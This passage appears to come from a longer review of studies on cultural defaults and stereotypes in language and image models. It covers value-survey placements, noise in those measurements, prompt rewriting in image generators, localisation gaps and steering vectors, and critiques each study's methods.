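The published analysis is mostly about gender. In the two larger models, stories for girls contained more words about warmth and relationships in every language. Qwen 3 8B had similar gender patterns in most languages, while Llama 3.1 8B's pattern in English had little in common with its pattern in several others. Llama also used words such as "obedient" and "diligent" more often in stories for Muslim families, and playful words more often in stories for Christian families. Only about half of the stories meant to be in Swahili were written in Swahili, so the Swahili results depend on the stories that passed the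 language check.

So the language of the prompt can change a story's assumptions even when the family stays the same, at least in some models. The dataset could be used to test whether the plot also changes with the language, but the analysis doesn't address this. Ouyang and colleagues also describe the original *Biased Tales* (2025), in which stories about non-Western children put more emphasis on tradition than on modern life. That pattern fits the Ghanaian dances better than the American stories, which are just as nostalgic.

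### Metaphors for five cultures

In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom. The model completed sentences such as "Death is like ..." for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil, and with no culture named. It made 20 attempts at each combination, producing 600 metaphors, all in English. The prompt told the model to avoid tourist clichés.

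Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 described a clay pot breaking and the air inside it rejoining the sky. Most of the metaphors for death in China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Neither image is a mistake, since the pot comes from the Hindu philosophy of Advaita Vedanta and the leaf from an old Chinese idiom. But someone who asked for a few ideas would get the same one several times. For most concepts, the metaphors were less varied when the prompt named a culture than when it named none.

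Chang and colleagues then tested whether the default metaphors, those without a specified culture, were closer in meaning to the American ones than to the others. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. In six of 20 comparisons, the default was significantly closer to the American metaphors, and in two it was closer to another country's (Japan's for success and Brazil's for freedom). The other 12 showed no significant difference. The American lean was clearest for death and time, and absent for family.

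The comparison may overstate how American the default metaphors are. Clay pots and fallen leaves pull the Indian and Chinese embeddings away from everything else, and default metaphors rarely mention any culture's symbols. If American metaphors also contain fewer such symbols, they will be closer to the default even if they express no American idea. With one model and five concepts, the result suggests that the default sometimes, but not always, leans American.

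### How image systems rewrite a request

In many image generators, a language model first rewrites the user's request into a longer description, and a second model turns this into a picture. Users usually can't turn off the rewriting, and they can't see it on the companies' websites. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected the rewritten descriptions from three commercial systems: OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image 1.5, and Google's Imagen 4.

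The WORLDVIEW test set starts from 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room" or "a couple". Each appears once in English with no place named, and once for each of 31 pairs of a language and a place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. That makes 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

When someone asked DALL-E 3 for an opposition politician in Australia, the hidden description put the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in the foreground. A request for a person doing sports in Egypt produced a runner by the Nile with the pyramids in the distance. With no country named, "a family" became five people of different ethnic backgrounds having a picnic in a park. They had sandwiches and a jug of lemonade on a checked blanket, a picnic more common in some countries than in others, although nothing in the scene identified a particular country.

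To measure how much naming a place changes the description, the researchers calculated

markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

where e₀ is the embedding of the rewritten prompt with no place, e₁ is the embedding of the version with a place, and the cosine is close to 1 when the two have similar meanings. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland had the highest, at up to 0.47. The baseline was in English, so some of the distance for Finland may come from the change of language or from translation. But the prompts for Britain, India and Australia were in English too, and the United States still came closest to the baseline.

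A large change isn't bad in itself, since a Finnish living room should look different from an American one. The second measure therefore captures whether the additions are repetitive:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place. Spread is the share of prompts to which the system added at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. In the Swiss and Nordic descriptions, prevalence was 15% to 22%, but spread was 77% to 96%. The systems added the same few words, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", to most scenes, including scenes of politics and advertising. They added pyramids and sphinxes to descriptions of Egypt, and sombreros, mariachi bands and cacti to descriptions of Mexico.

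The paper's abstract describes the problem as one for "non-Western and non-Anglophone contexts", but the results don't fit that division neatly. Switzerland and Finland, both Western European, were among the most flattened places, while Romania was among the least, along with Germany and the United States. The systems separated the United States from most other places more clearly than they separated Western places from non-Western ones.

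### What comparing the prompts proves

An image model might draw a koala in any Australian scene, even if the rewritten prompt didn't mention one. To test whether the rewriting made a difference, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two open image models that do no rewriting, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They kept all other settings the same, so any consistent difference between the two sets of images had to come from the text. A third model then described each picture in words, which the researchers could count.

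They did this for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English. Words such as "kangaroo" and "outback" for Australia, or "pub" and "cobblestone" for Britain, were distinctive only in the pictures from rewritten prompts. Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux. India was a partial exception because the image models already produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts. The rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

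A further test on Switzerland separated the effects of rewriting and translation. The rewriting added lederhosen and fondue, while translating the prompt changed the pictures in ways that had little to do with culture. Language can matter more elsewhere. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, in *SoS* (2026), tested seven image models with 171 cultural identities in 14 languages. In six of the seven models, at least two of the prompt languages strongly influenced the pictures, often pushing them toward a stereotype.

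The causal finding is solid for the cases it covers, with two qualifications. The researchers couldn't turn off rewriting inside the commercial products, so they tested the rewritten text on other image models instead. They also used a small, cheap model to do the rewriting for GPT-Image, and a stronger one might write better descriptions, or just more elaborate ones. The experiment explains only how stereotypes get into pictures of named places, and doesn't show that rewriting makes an unnamed place look American.

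### The unmarked norm and the outsider's stereotype

Linguists call a category unmarked when people treat it as normal and don't bother to name it. A default can be an unmarked norm when the user names no place and the result contains one society's assumptions without any sign that they are local. The American dinner hour that ChatGPT assumed is an example. A default can also be an outsider's stereotype, which appears when the user names a place and the model adds whatever foreigners associate with it. Rettberg and Wigers point out that a model trained on tourist websites will connect fjords with cruises and the Disney film *Frozen*, while a local newspaper would connect them with ferries, bridges and fishing.

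Missing knowledge explains only some of the stereotypes. In TALES, a study of 540 generated stories set in India, annotators from the regions concerned found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88% of the stories. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) found that the models mostly had the relevant facts but failed to use them when writing freely. Some stereotypes are also more offensive than others. Bhatt and colleagues matched the words that marked each nationality against a list of known stereotypes. For most countries with matches, people had rated the matching stereotypes as neutral or harmless, but for 19 countries, mainly in Africa and West Asia, the average rating was offensive.

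Models stereotype Americans too. When the prompt says "American", GPT-4o mini writes about last trains and harvest festivals, and DALL-E 3 adds eagles and picket fences. In Bhatt and colleagues' test of GPT-4o mini, the United States had the second-highest share of stereotypical words after Australia, though at only 1.3%. But Americans can leave their country out of the prompt and still get something fairly familiar. A Finn who does the same may get a scene from another country, and one who mentions Finland may get a stereotype such as snow.

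The two forms also need different tests. A reader can easily spot a koala, but a missing local alternative is much harder to notice, and finding it usually requires comparing the output with responses to other prompts or with what local people write. Counting local references is a poor test because the Australian politician with the koala and the Opera House would score highly, even though those references are stereotypes.

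## What value surveys show about models and how reliable they are

Value surveys provide an average to compare a model's answers with, such as the average Norwegian answer to how important God is in one's life. No such average exists for Norwegian stories. A model's distance from the survey average is informative only if the model's own answers are meaningful.

### Placing a model on the map

The best-known measurements use the Inglehart-Welzel map, on which the World Values Survey places societies using ten questions. Eight ask how happy people are, whether most people can be trusted, whether they have signed a petition, whether more respect for authority would be good, how important God is to them, how proud they are of their nationality, and whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified. The other two ask people to choose the most important aims for their country and the qualities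 that children should learn at home.

The questions use different scales, so researchers first standardise the answers. They subtract the average across all respondents from each answer, then divide the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary. In the survey data used in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), the average answer on homosexuality is 3.6 out of 10 and the standard deviation is 3.2. An answer of 10 becomes (10 − 3.6) / 3.2, or 2.

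A method called principal component analysis then looks for a weighted sum of the ten standardised answers that captures as much of the variation between people as possible, and for a second sum that captures as much as possible of what is left. The first sum runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as trust and tolerance. The second runs from traditional to secular-rational values, which give less weight to religion and authority. Tao and colleagues rescaled the two sums to match the published map:

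x = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

y = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its people's positions. The two components capture only 39% of the variation in the answers, so two models at the same point on the map can still give different answers to many of the questions.

To place a model, researchers give it the same questions, standardise its answers using the human averages and apply the same weights. Tao and colleagues introduced each question with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", or one of nine similar sentences, and averaged the results. Standardised answers average zero, which puts the average respondent at about (0.4, 0). If the instruction is taken literally, that position is the correct answer, and a model that described the average human accurately would land there.

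### Five GPT models among 107 countries

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. All five scored far toward self-expression and were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. The models differed more on the traditional-secular scale, with no trend over time.

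The researchers then named a country in the prompt, as in "You are an average human being born in Jordan and living in Jordan". This reduced the average distance between GPT-4o and the named country from 2.42 to 1.57, and brought the model closer to 71% of the countries. Its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland also rose. GPT-4o may have exaggerated Finnish values, but the distances don't show which way its answers moved.

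Asking for a single answer may also be part of the problem. An average of 3.6 out of 10 can come from many people who answer 1 and some who answer 10, and no single reply represents them all. Daryani and colleagues asked four models from 2026 to estimate what share of a country's adults would choose each option. They used 40 countries and a map with smaller units, on which the average country lies 0.40 from the centre. When the prompt named a country, the models' estimates were on average 0.15 to 0.24 away from its latest survey results. When it named no country, they were 0.49 to 0.62 away. The models' picture of a country was somewhat out of date, matching surveys from an average of 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one.

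This is mostly a test of cultural knowledge, since the models were estimating other people's answers. But the prompt that named no country, only "a population of adults", also reveals a default. Each of Daryani and colleagues' four models gave this population answers closest to its own estimates for Uruguay, Argentina or Taiwan. The United States was among the three closest countries for every model except Claude Opus 4.8. Germany and the Netherlands were also in the sample, but neither was among the five closest for any model, so the default adult in these newer models is not a northern European. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a model can describe people in general one way and answer differently when asked to answer for itself.

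### How much of a position is noise

A model can answer the same question differently when asked again, or when the instructions change slightly. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) measured both effects in 12 models, most of them small, using a map of 88 countries. The researchers asked each model every question with 30 different instructions. Ten used the neutral sentences from Tao and colleagues' study. Ten had a friendly tone, with phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and ten had what the researchers call a combative tone, telling the model to be direct or decisive. They also repeated one neutral instruction ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's random choices.

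For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers over the ten repeats, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 instructions. σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means the model's own inconsistency is larger than the typical difference between models.

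The worst case was AceGPT, a model with extra training in Arabic, whose ratio on the abortion question was (4.12 + 3.97) / 1.46, or about 5.5. A standard deviation of about 4 on a scale from 1 to 10 means that its answers fell near both ends.

Of the 117 combinations of model and question with a usable ratio, 49 had a ratio above 1. The table shows each model's position under the neutral instructions, where a higher x means stronger self-expression values and a higher y means more secular values.

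| Model | x | y | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
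| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | none | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT 7B | none | none | 4 of 9 |

The formula overstates the total noise, because independent sources of noise partly cancel out. Statisticians usually combine them by adding the squares of their sizes and taking the square root. With the published figures, that would bring roughly a dozen of the 49 ratios below 1. But the ratios for commercial models are too low, because the researchers couldn't fully vary the random seeds. They couldn't vary them at all for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is the only reason its σ_seed is zero.

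Changing only the tone of the instructions shifted Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study, but shifted Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models toward secular and self-expression values, so a researcher could make models look more Western just by changing the tone.

A model's nearest country is therefore not a reliable result. In Nguyen and Ahmad's rerun, GPT-4o landed about 0.45 units from the reference position taken from the earlier study. That is more than twice its earlier distance from Finland, although the smaller set of countries may explain part of the difference. Rankings of models are unreliable for the same reason. Labels such as "Chinese model" don't predict a position either. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B come from the same company and model family, yet they are 4.8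 units apart, farther than GPT-4o was from Jordan.

### What survives the noise

The "signal" in the ratio is the spread between models, so a high ratio makes it hard to tell models apart but leaves open whether they share a lean. Suppose 12 models all rate the justifiability of homosexuality between 7.9 and 8.1, and each model's rating varies by 0.3 from one try to the next. The ratio would be well above 1, and nobody could say which model was the most tolerant. But people in the surveyed countries average 3.6, so all 12 models would still clearly be more tolerant than the average person there.

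The models appear to share a lean toward self-expression values. All ten models with a position on the map, including the four Chinese ones, fell in its self-expressive half. This is weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because models learn from largely the same web pages and sometimes from one another's answers.

Nguyen and Ahmad call this a Western bias, which slightly overstates what the models' positions on the map show. The self-expressive half of the map also contains Uruguay, and Gemma 2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are only moderately far into it. All the questions were also in English, so the lean might look different in Chinese or Arabic.

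Another reason for caution is that random answers would also land in this half. Most people say that they are proud of their nationality, that God is important to them and that abortion is hard to justify. Someone who answered at random would come out near the middle of each scale, and so would look less patriotic, less religious and more permissive than most people. Based on the averages and standard deviations that Daryani and colleagues published, this person would be 0.41 units toward the secular end of their map and 0.17 toward self-expression, about as far from the centre as a typical country.

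A model that always chose the middle of the scale would end up in nearly the same place, and some models come close to this. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) found in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* that 40% of a small Qwen model's answers to direct survey questions were a 5 or 6 out of 10. Evasive or random answers could therefore explain a mild lean like Gemma's, but not GPT-4o's position. GPT-4o sat right beside Finland on Daryani and colleagues' map, where the most self-expressive countries are about 0.7 units from the centre. Random answers would move a model only a quarter of that distance.

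Consistent answers don't prove that a model has values. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time they answered. The answer is therefore reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree. It would be a valid measure of values only if it reflected what the question was designed to capture in people, and the noise-to-signal ratio can't show whether it does.

### When a model refuses to answer

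Under all 30 instructions, Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are. AceGPT refused to answer how proud it was of its nationality, which is reasonable because a program has no nationality. A position on the map requires ten answers, so neither model has one.

These gaps are hard to repair because they don't occur at random. Developers train models to avoid giving opinions on contested subjects, including many of those on which countries differ most. Researchers can't place a model that follows this training well on the map, however strong its leanings are elsewhere. Recording its refusals as zero variation would make it look perfectly consistent, while excluding such models would limit the sample to those that give opinions.

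Rewording a question to get an answer can also make the results noisier. AceGPT sometimes refused to answer when asked how important God was in its life, so Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead. That version had the highest median noise-to-signal ratio of the ten questions, 1.45. When they went back to the original wording, the median fell to 0.95.

Giving a model more information about a country can also make it refuse more often. When Dang and colleagues told a small Llama model only that it was a person living in a certain country, it refused to answer 10% of the questions. When they gave it a detailed profile based on that country's survey results, it refused 30%. Comparing the two prompts would therefore mean comparing answers to different sets of questions.

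### When the format decides the result

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind these surveys on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first was stability, meaning that a model's preferences stay the same when only the presentation changes. For 180 questions from an international opinion survey, they reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

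They found similar problems when they tested values indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated them as an employer might. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating a letter greatly changed its preference between long-term and short-term thinking, but hardly affected its attitude to hierarchy.

The second assumption was extrapolability, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. The researchers grouped countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions would give the same groups. With only a few, the match was close to chance for both real survey data and models imitating the countries, so the problem isn't specific to AI. A model's position based on ten questions is therefore weak evidence of its views on, say, saving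 money or obeying a boss.

A different questionnaire can give different results. For *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten American and Chinese models to answer the 24 questions of the Values Survey Module, developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers stayed close to the middle on nearly every dimension, whatever the country. The models' errors were smallest for India, but only because Indians' actual scores are close to the world average. To correct for this, the researchers divided each country's distance from the world average by the models' error for that country. The United States came first on this measure with 1.99, ahead of Germany with 1.13. Chinese models also matched Americans better than Chinese people.

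A program that gave the world average for every country would score 1 on this measure. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so for most countries, using the world average worked better than asking the models to imitate the country. Sukiennik and colleagues found that models imitate Americans better than they imitate people from other countries, which is different from defaulting to American values.

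The third assumption was steerability, that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. Khan and colleagues compared models with people from 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt with example answers reduced this to 1.9, so another country's answers were still closer on average than a model's. These results seem to conflict with the good ones from Daryani and colleagues, who tested newer models and let them give percentages. Khan and colleagues' models had to choose one point on a four-point scale. A single choice is usually more extreme than a national average, which probably accounts for some of the distance.

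The clearest example of a result that depends on the answer format is how GPT-4o values human lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made GPT-4o choose between outcomes such as saving some number of people in one country or in another. They concluded that it valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pair of 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and also found that GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in 100% of the comparisons, so every country received the same score.

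The ranking may still reflect a real tendency, because GPT-4o may have learned that "no preference" is the polite answer and still lean one way when it has to choose, as it might have to if it were allocating aid. But the forced choices alone don't establish that GPT-4o values some lives more, because it never favored any when it could answer "no preference". The ranking also doesn't fit a simple story about Western bias well, since it put American lives below Chinese and Pakistani ones.

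### From questionnaires to conversations

Models, like people, often say one thing in a survey and do another. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial differences between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) describes a test that gives people and models the same values questionnaire and the same everyday decisions, to compare the gap between answers and decisions in each. In a related test, when models had to play someone who held a value, they became worse at choosing the action that fitted it, by up to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

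Dang and colleagues used the same map but tested decisions instead of opinions. For example, they replaced a question about how important religion is with a choice about whether to support a company's plan to swap religious holidays for elective ones. The three small models they tested gave more secular and more self-expressive answers in these scenarios than on direct questions. Direct questions may therefore understate the models' lean toward these values, or the scenarios may measure something slightly different. When 65 people in Vietnam answered both versions, their survey answers predicted their scenario choices for only six of the ten topics.

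The scenarios also force a choice between two options, a weakness they share with the comparison of lives. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot asked about the holiday policy could list arguments for both sides, suggest a compromise or ask what the staff want. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses a test closer to ordinary conversation. A model first rates whether advice in a given situation should encourage each of ten values, including tradition and independence of thought, and then writes a reply to the person involved. This could reveal a model that rates tradition highly and then tells a daughter to move out of her parents' house.

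## What models do by default and when told where the user lives

Dictionaries translate the Indonesian word *malu* as "shame" or "embarrassment", but anthropologists describe it as closer to an awareness of one's place among other people. Someone might feel it after speaking out of turn in front of elders. In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, the anthropologist Barkin (2026) describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the word. All three mentioned its social side when asked for a definition. When a question used the word in a scenario without asking what it meant, they treated it as a private feeling, and one reply suggested managing it through self-reflection and confidence-building. The models could evidently describe the social meaning but didn't apply it to the scenario, though the essay doesn't report how many questions Barkin asked.

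To measure a model's defaults and how much a cultural cue changes them, researchers ask the same question with and without the cue and compare the answers. The comparison is difficult because a cue can change several things at once and researchers have to decide which answer counts as local.

### A language without a country

Veselovsky and colleagues tested models with about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on the United States, France, Russia, Turkey and Bangladesh. In a typical question, the model had to choose which city the user probably lives in, Chicago or Istanbul. Others covered names, food, drink, laws and customs. Most questions offered one American answer and one from elsewhere. The researchers asked each question in English and in the local language, both with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

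They then compared two of the four versions. The explicit-implicit localisation gap is

gap = P(local answer | English question, country stated) − P(local answer | local-language question, no country stated)

where P is the probability that the model gives the local answer. If a model picks Istanbul 95% of the time after reading "I live in Turkey" in English, and 60% of the time when the question is simply in Turkish, the gap is 35 points.

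The gap was usually above 10 points across the seven models, and it was smaller in larger models. It was 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 22 in the 27-billion version. For Llama 3.1, it was 37 points at 8 billion parameters and 20 at 70 billion. Aya 8B had the largest gap, 68 points in Bengali, although its developers built it for many languages.

The formula changes the language and the stated country at the same time, so a model that processes Bengali poorly will have a large gap regardless of how much information it has about Bangladesh. Aya also failed to give a valid answer to 11–18% of the questions that stated no country. A cleaner comparison would keep the language fixed and add only the sentence about the country. The American questions do this because both versions are in English. In one set of tests, Gemma 2 9B picked the American answer 90% of the time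 when the prompt mentioned the United States and 60% of the time when it didn't.

That 60% is lower than one would expect from a model with an American default, since guessing gives 50%. When the researchers offered five answers, one from each country, Gemma chose the American one 22% of the time in English, compared with 20% for guessing. Asked in Russian to choose between two answers, it chose the Russian one 55% of the time. So in these tests, Gemma's limited use of the language as a cue was a bigger problem than any insistence on American answers. The format may partly explain these results, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the two answers, and a model that always picked the first would therefore score exactly 50%.

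Some of the questions also give the model very little information. Nobody can tell from one English sentence whether the writer's name is Bill or Sergey, so it was sensible that GPT-4o often declined to guess. The analysis includes these refusals, so they probably widen GPT-4o's gap.

The gap shrank greatly when the prompt began with a single local word, but that result may slightly overstate the improvement. One of the four words for each country was the name of a city, so some prompts began with "Istanbul" and then asked a question that offered Istanbul as an answer.

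### What naming the country does to longer answers

To test longer text, Veselovsky and colleagues wrote 24 open prompts, such as requests for a story about a boy and his kite or a recipe for a local dish. They collected 30 replies to each, with and without a stated country, and used embeddings to measure how similar the replies were. Stating the country made the replies more similar in all five models tested. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 in GPT-4o, which is within the margin of error. The increase is consistent with Gemini's repeated use of clay pots in its metaphors for death in India.

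GPT-4o also compared pairs of replies and picked the more stereotypical one. For Gemma 2 9B, it picked the reply written when the model was told the user's country in 13% to 40% of pairs, depending on the language, and the reply written without that information in about 1% at most. The 40% figure was for English replies to someone who lived in the United States.

This comparison is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it seems, because a story about a kite that mentions no country can't contain many stereotypes about one. GPT-4o also judged the replies given when the country was stated to be more faithful to the culture, so replies rated as more stereotypical may partly just be more Turkish. Only readers from those countries could tell the difference, and the study included none.

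The default in open text wasn't always American either. Asked in English for a local dish, Gemma offered ribollita, a Tuscan bread soup. When the user said they lived in the United States, it offered shrimp and grits.

### Adding the country inside the model

Veselovsky and colleagues also found a way to supply the country without mentioning it in the prompt. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation, and passes it on to the next layer. The numbers at the last layer determine the next token.

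The researchers first looked for the layers where cultural information affects the answer. They ran Gemma 2 9B on a question in Russian, copied the last token's activation at one layer, and pasted it into the model's run on the same question in English. If the English answer changed from George to Sergey, the pasted activation carried information about the culture. One version labelled its options with letters and the other with numbers, so the researchers could tell whether they had merely pasted in a finished answer. The cultural effect was strongest between about layers 23 and 30. When a sentence about the country supplied the cue instead of the language, the effect appeared in the same layers and was stronger.

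They then built a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model toward a culture:

1. Take many questions, each with and without "I live in Turkey".
2. Record the last token's activation at one layer for every prompt.
3. Average the activations for the prompts with the sentence, average those for the prompts without it, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the vector v.
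4. When the model answers a new question that names no country, replace its activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

If activations had only two numbers, averages of (3, 1) and (2, 2) would give v = (1, −1). With α = 2, an activation of (5, 4) would become (7, 2). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B gave the local answer, with a vector built from prompts in the local languages.

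| Questions | No country stated | Steering vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Food, traditions and laws | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test of customs | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Steering recovered about two thirds of the benefit of stating the country on questions about cities, but about a fifth on questions about food, traditions and laws. A vector built from English prompts did slightly better on the last two rows and worse on cities. The vector seems better at conveying which country is meant than at bringing out what people do there.

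A vector built only from questions about names worked nearly as well on the other topics, so it represents more than a list of Turkish names. The average of the other countries' vectors also helped, even though it contained nothing about the country in question. The average vector may have represented "not American", which would be enough in the two-option test, where the only alternative was an American answer. This would fit with the test's questions about the United States, where the average vector worked best when the researchers subtracted it. With five options, however, adding it raised local answers from 29% to 57% in Russian and from 22% to 37% for the United States, so it must represent something more, perhaps an instruction to use whatever the language implies.

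In longer text, steered replies were more varied than replies to prompts that stated the country, and GPT-4o judged them more faithful in every language but Turkish. However, the published examples include errors. For a traditional dance, the Turkish vector produced the dabke, which the model itself placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine, and the Bangladeshi vector produced a temple dance from Tamil Nadu, in the far south of India. For a local dish, the Russian vector produced "Ukrainian" borscht. These few examples can't show how common such errors are, but they suggest that a vector can steer a model to the right region but the wrong country. The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which developers have but users of commercial chatbots don't.

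### Four answers that are all correct

*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 304 questions about food, family and leisure, and treats all four answers to each question as correct. The four answers come from four of 12 places: Algeria, Assam in India, China, Ethiopia, Greece, Indonesia, Northern Nigeria, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Java. For example, one question asks what people usually have for breakfast, and the options are eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom). The model is given the answers without the places.

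Six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, answered at four levels of context:

- **No context:** the question and the options.
- **Location:** a line stating that the user is in, say, West Java.
- **Location and preference:** a further line stating that the user wants a "locally appropriate, familiar realistic choice".
- **Facts only:** one sentence about each option, such as that porridge is a common breakfast in West Java, but nothing about the user.

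Some places come up more often than others, so the researchers adjusted for that. For each culture c, they divided the number of times a model selected its answer, s, by the number of times that answer appeared, a. They then divided by the sum of these rates over all cultures:

share(c) = (s_c / a_c) / Σ (s / a)

Suppose a test has 100 questions, all with a British and an Ethiopian answer to choose from and half with a Greek answer too. A model picks the British answer 60 times and each of the others 20 times. The rates are 60/100 = 0.6 for Britain, 20/100 = 0.2 for Ethiopia and 20/50 = 0.4 for Greece. Dividing each rate by their sum, 1.2, gives shares of 50%, 17% and 33%. Greece's share is twice Ethiopia's because the model picked the two answers equally often, but the Greek answer was available half as often.

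With no context, the United Kingdom had an average share of 18% and the United States 17%. Their combined 35% is about twice the 17% that two of the 12 cultures would have if all shares were equal. China, South Korea and Spain had 9% to 10% each, and Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria had 3% each. Each question offers four answers, so the 12 selection rates average about 25% and add up to about 300%. Multiplying a culture's share by three therefore gives a rough estimate of how often the models picked its answer when it was offered, which is about 55% of the time for the United Kingdom and 9% for Northern Nigeria.

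Arora and colleagues call any departure from equal shares a bias, though equal shares are only one standard of fairness. They also assume that picking toast means preferring Britain. People eat toast and eggs in many countries, and the question is about what people usually have for breakfast, with no country specified. A model that gave the most widespread answer would often pick eggs or toast, and would be scored as preferring the United States or Britain. The researchers had removed the country names from questions written about particular countries, which makes it more likely that an answer fits several countries. They didn't check how common each answer is in the other 11 places.

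The prompts were also all in English, so it was reasonable to guess that the user was British or American. English can't be the whole explanation, because Nigeria's official language is English and its northern region came last, while China and South Korea did well. Generic answers could explain more of the pattern. The 35% is therefore probably too high as a measure of preference for British and American customs, but finding out by how much would require asking the same questions in other languages and counting the places where each answer is common.

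Adding a sentence of facts about each option changed the models' choices little. Options from the United States and the United Kingdom together still made up 36% of choices, and Ethiopia's share rose from 3.0% to 4.5%. Arora and colleagues conclude that the preference is deeply entrenched in the models. But telling a model that porridge is common in West Java gives it no reason to choose porridge for a user who could be anywhere.

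### Whether prompting widened the gap

Stating the user's location changed the answers. The models picked the answer from the stated place 43% to 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the prompt also asked for something locally appropriate, the range was 50% to 66%. These are averages, and the rates differed widely between places. Even with both the location and the request for something local in the prompt, the models picked the local answer only 41% of the time for users in Northern Nigeria, 49% for users in Ethiopia and 55% for users in Assam.

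Arora and colleagues report that prompting widened the gap between four "high-resource" cultures (the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea and China) and three "low-resource" ones (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam). In all six models, the gap grew from 10–12 points without context to 15–19 points with the strongest prompt. The researchers warn that a chatbot that adapts to its users' locations could favour well-represented cultures even more.

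The two gaps don't seem to be on the same scale. Without context, the gap is between shares, and the 12 shares must add up to 100%. The paper doesn't define shares for prompts that state a location, but the size of the second gap suggests that it compares how often models picked the stated place's answer. Each of those rates can be as high as 100%, so the gaps between them can be larger.

The same multiplication by three puts both on one scale. Without context, the models picked the high-resource answers about 41% of the time when they were on offer, and the low-resource ones about 11%, a gap of 30 points. With the strongest prompt, the low-resource answers rose to 48%. If the later gap is a difference between rates, the high-resource answers rose to about 65%, and prompting narrowed the gap by nearly half, to 17 points.

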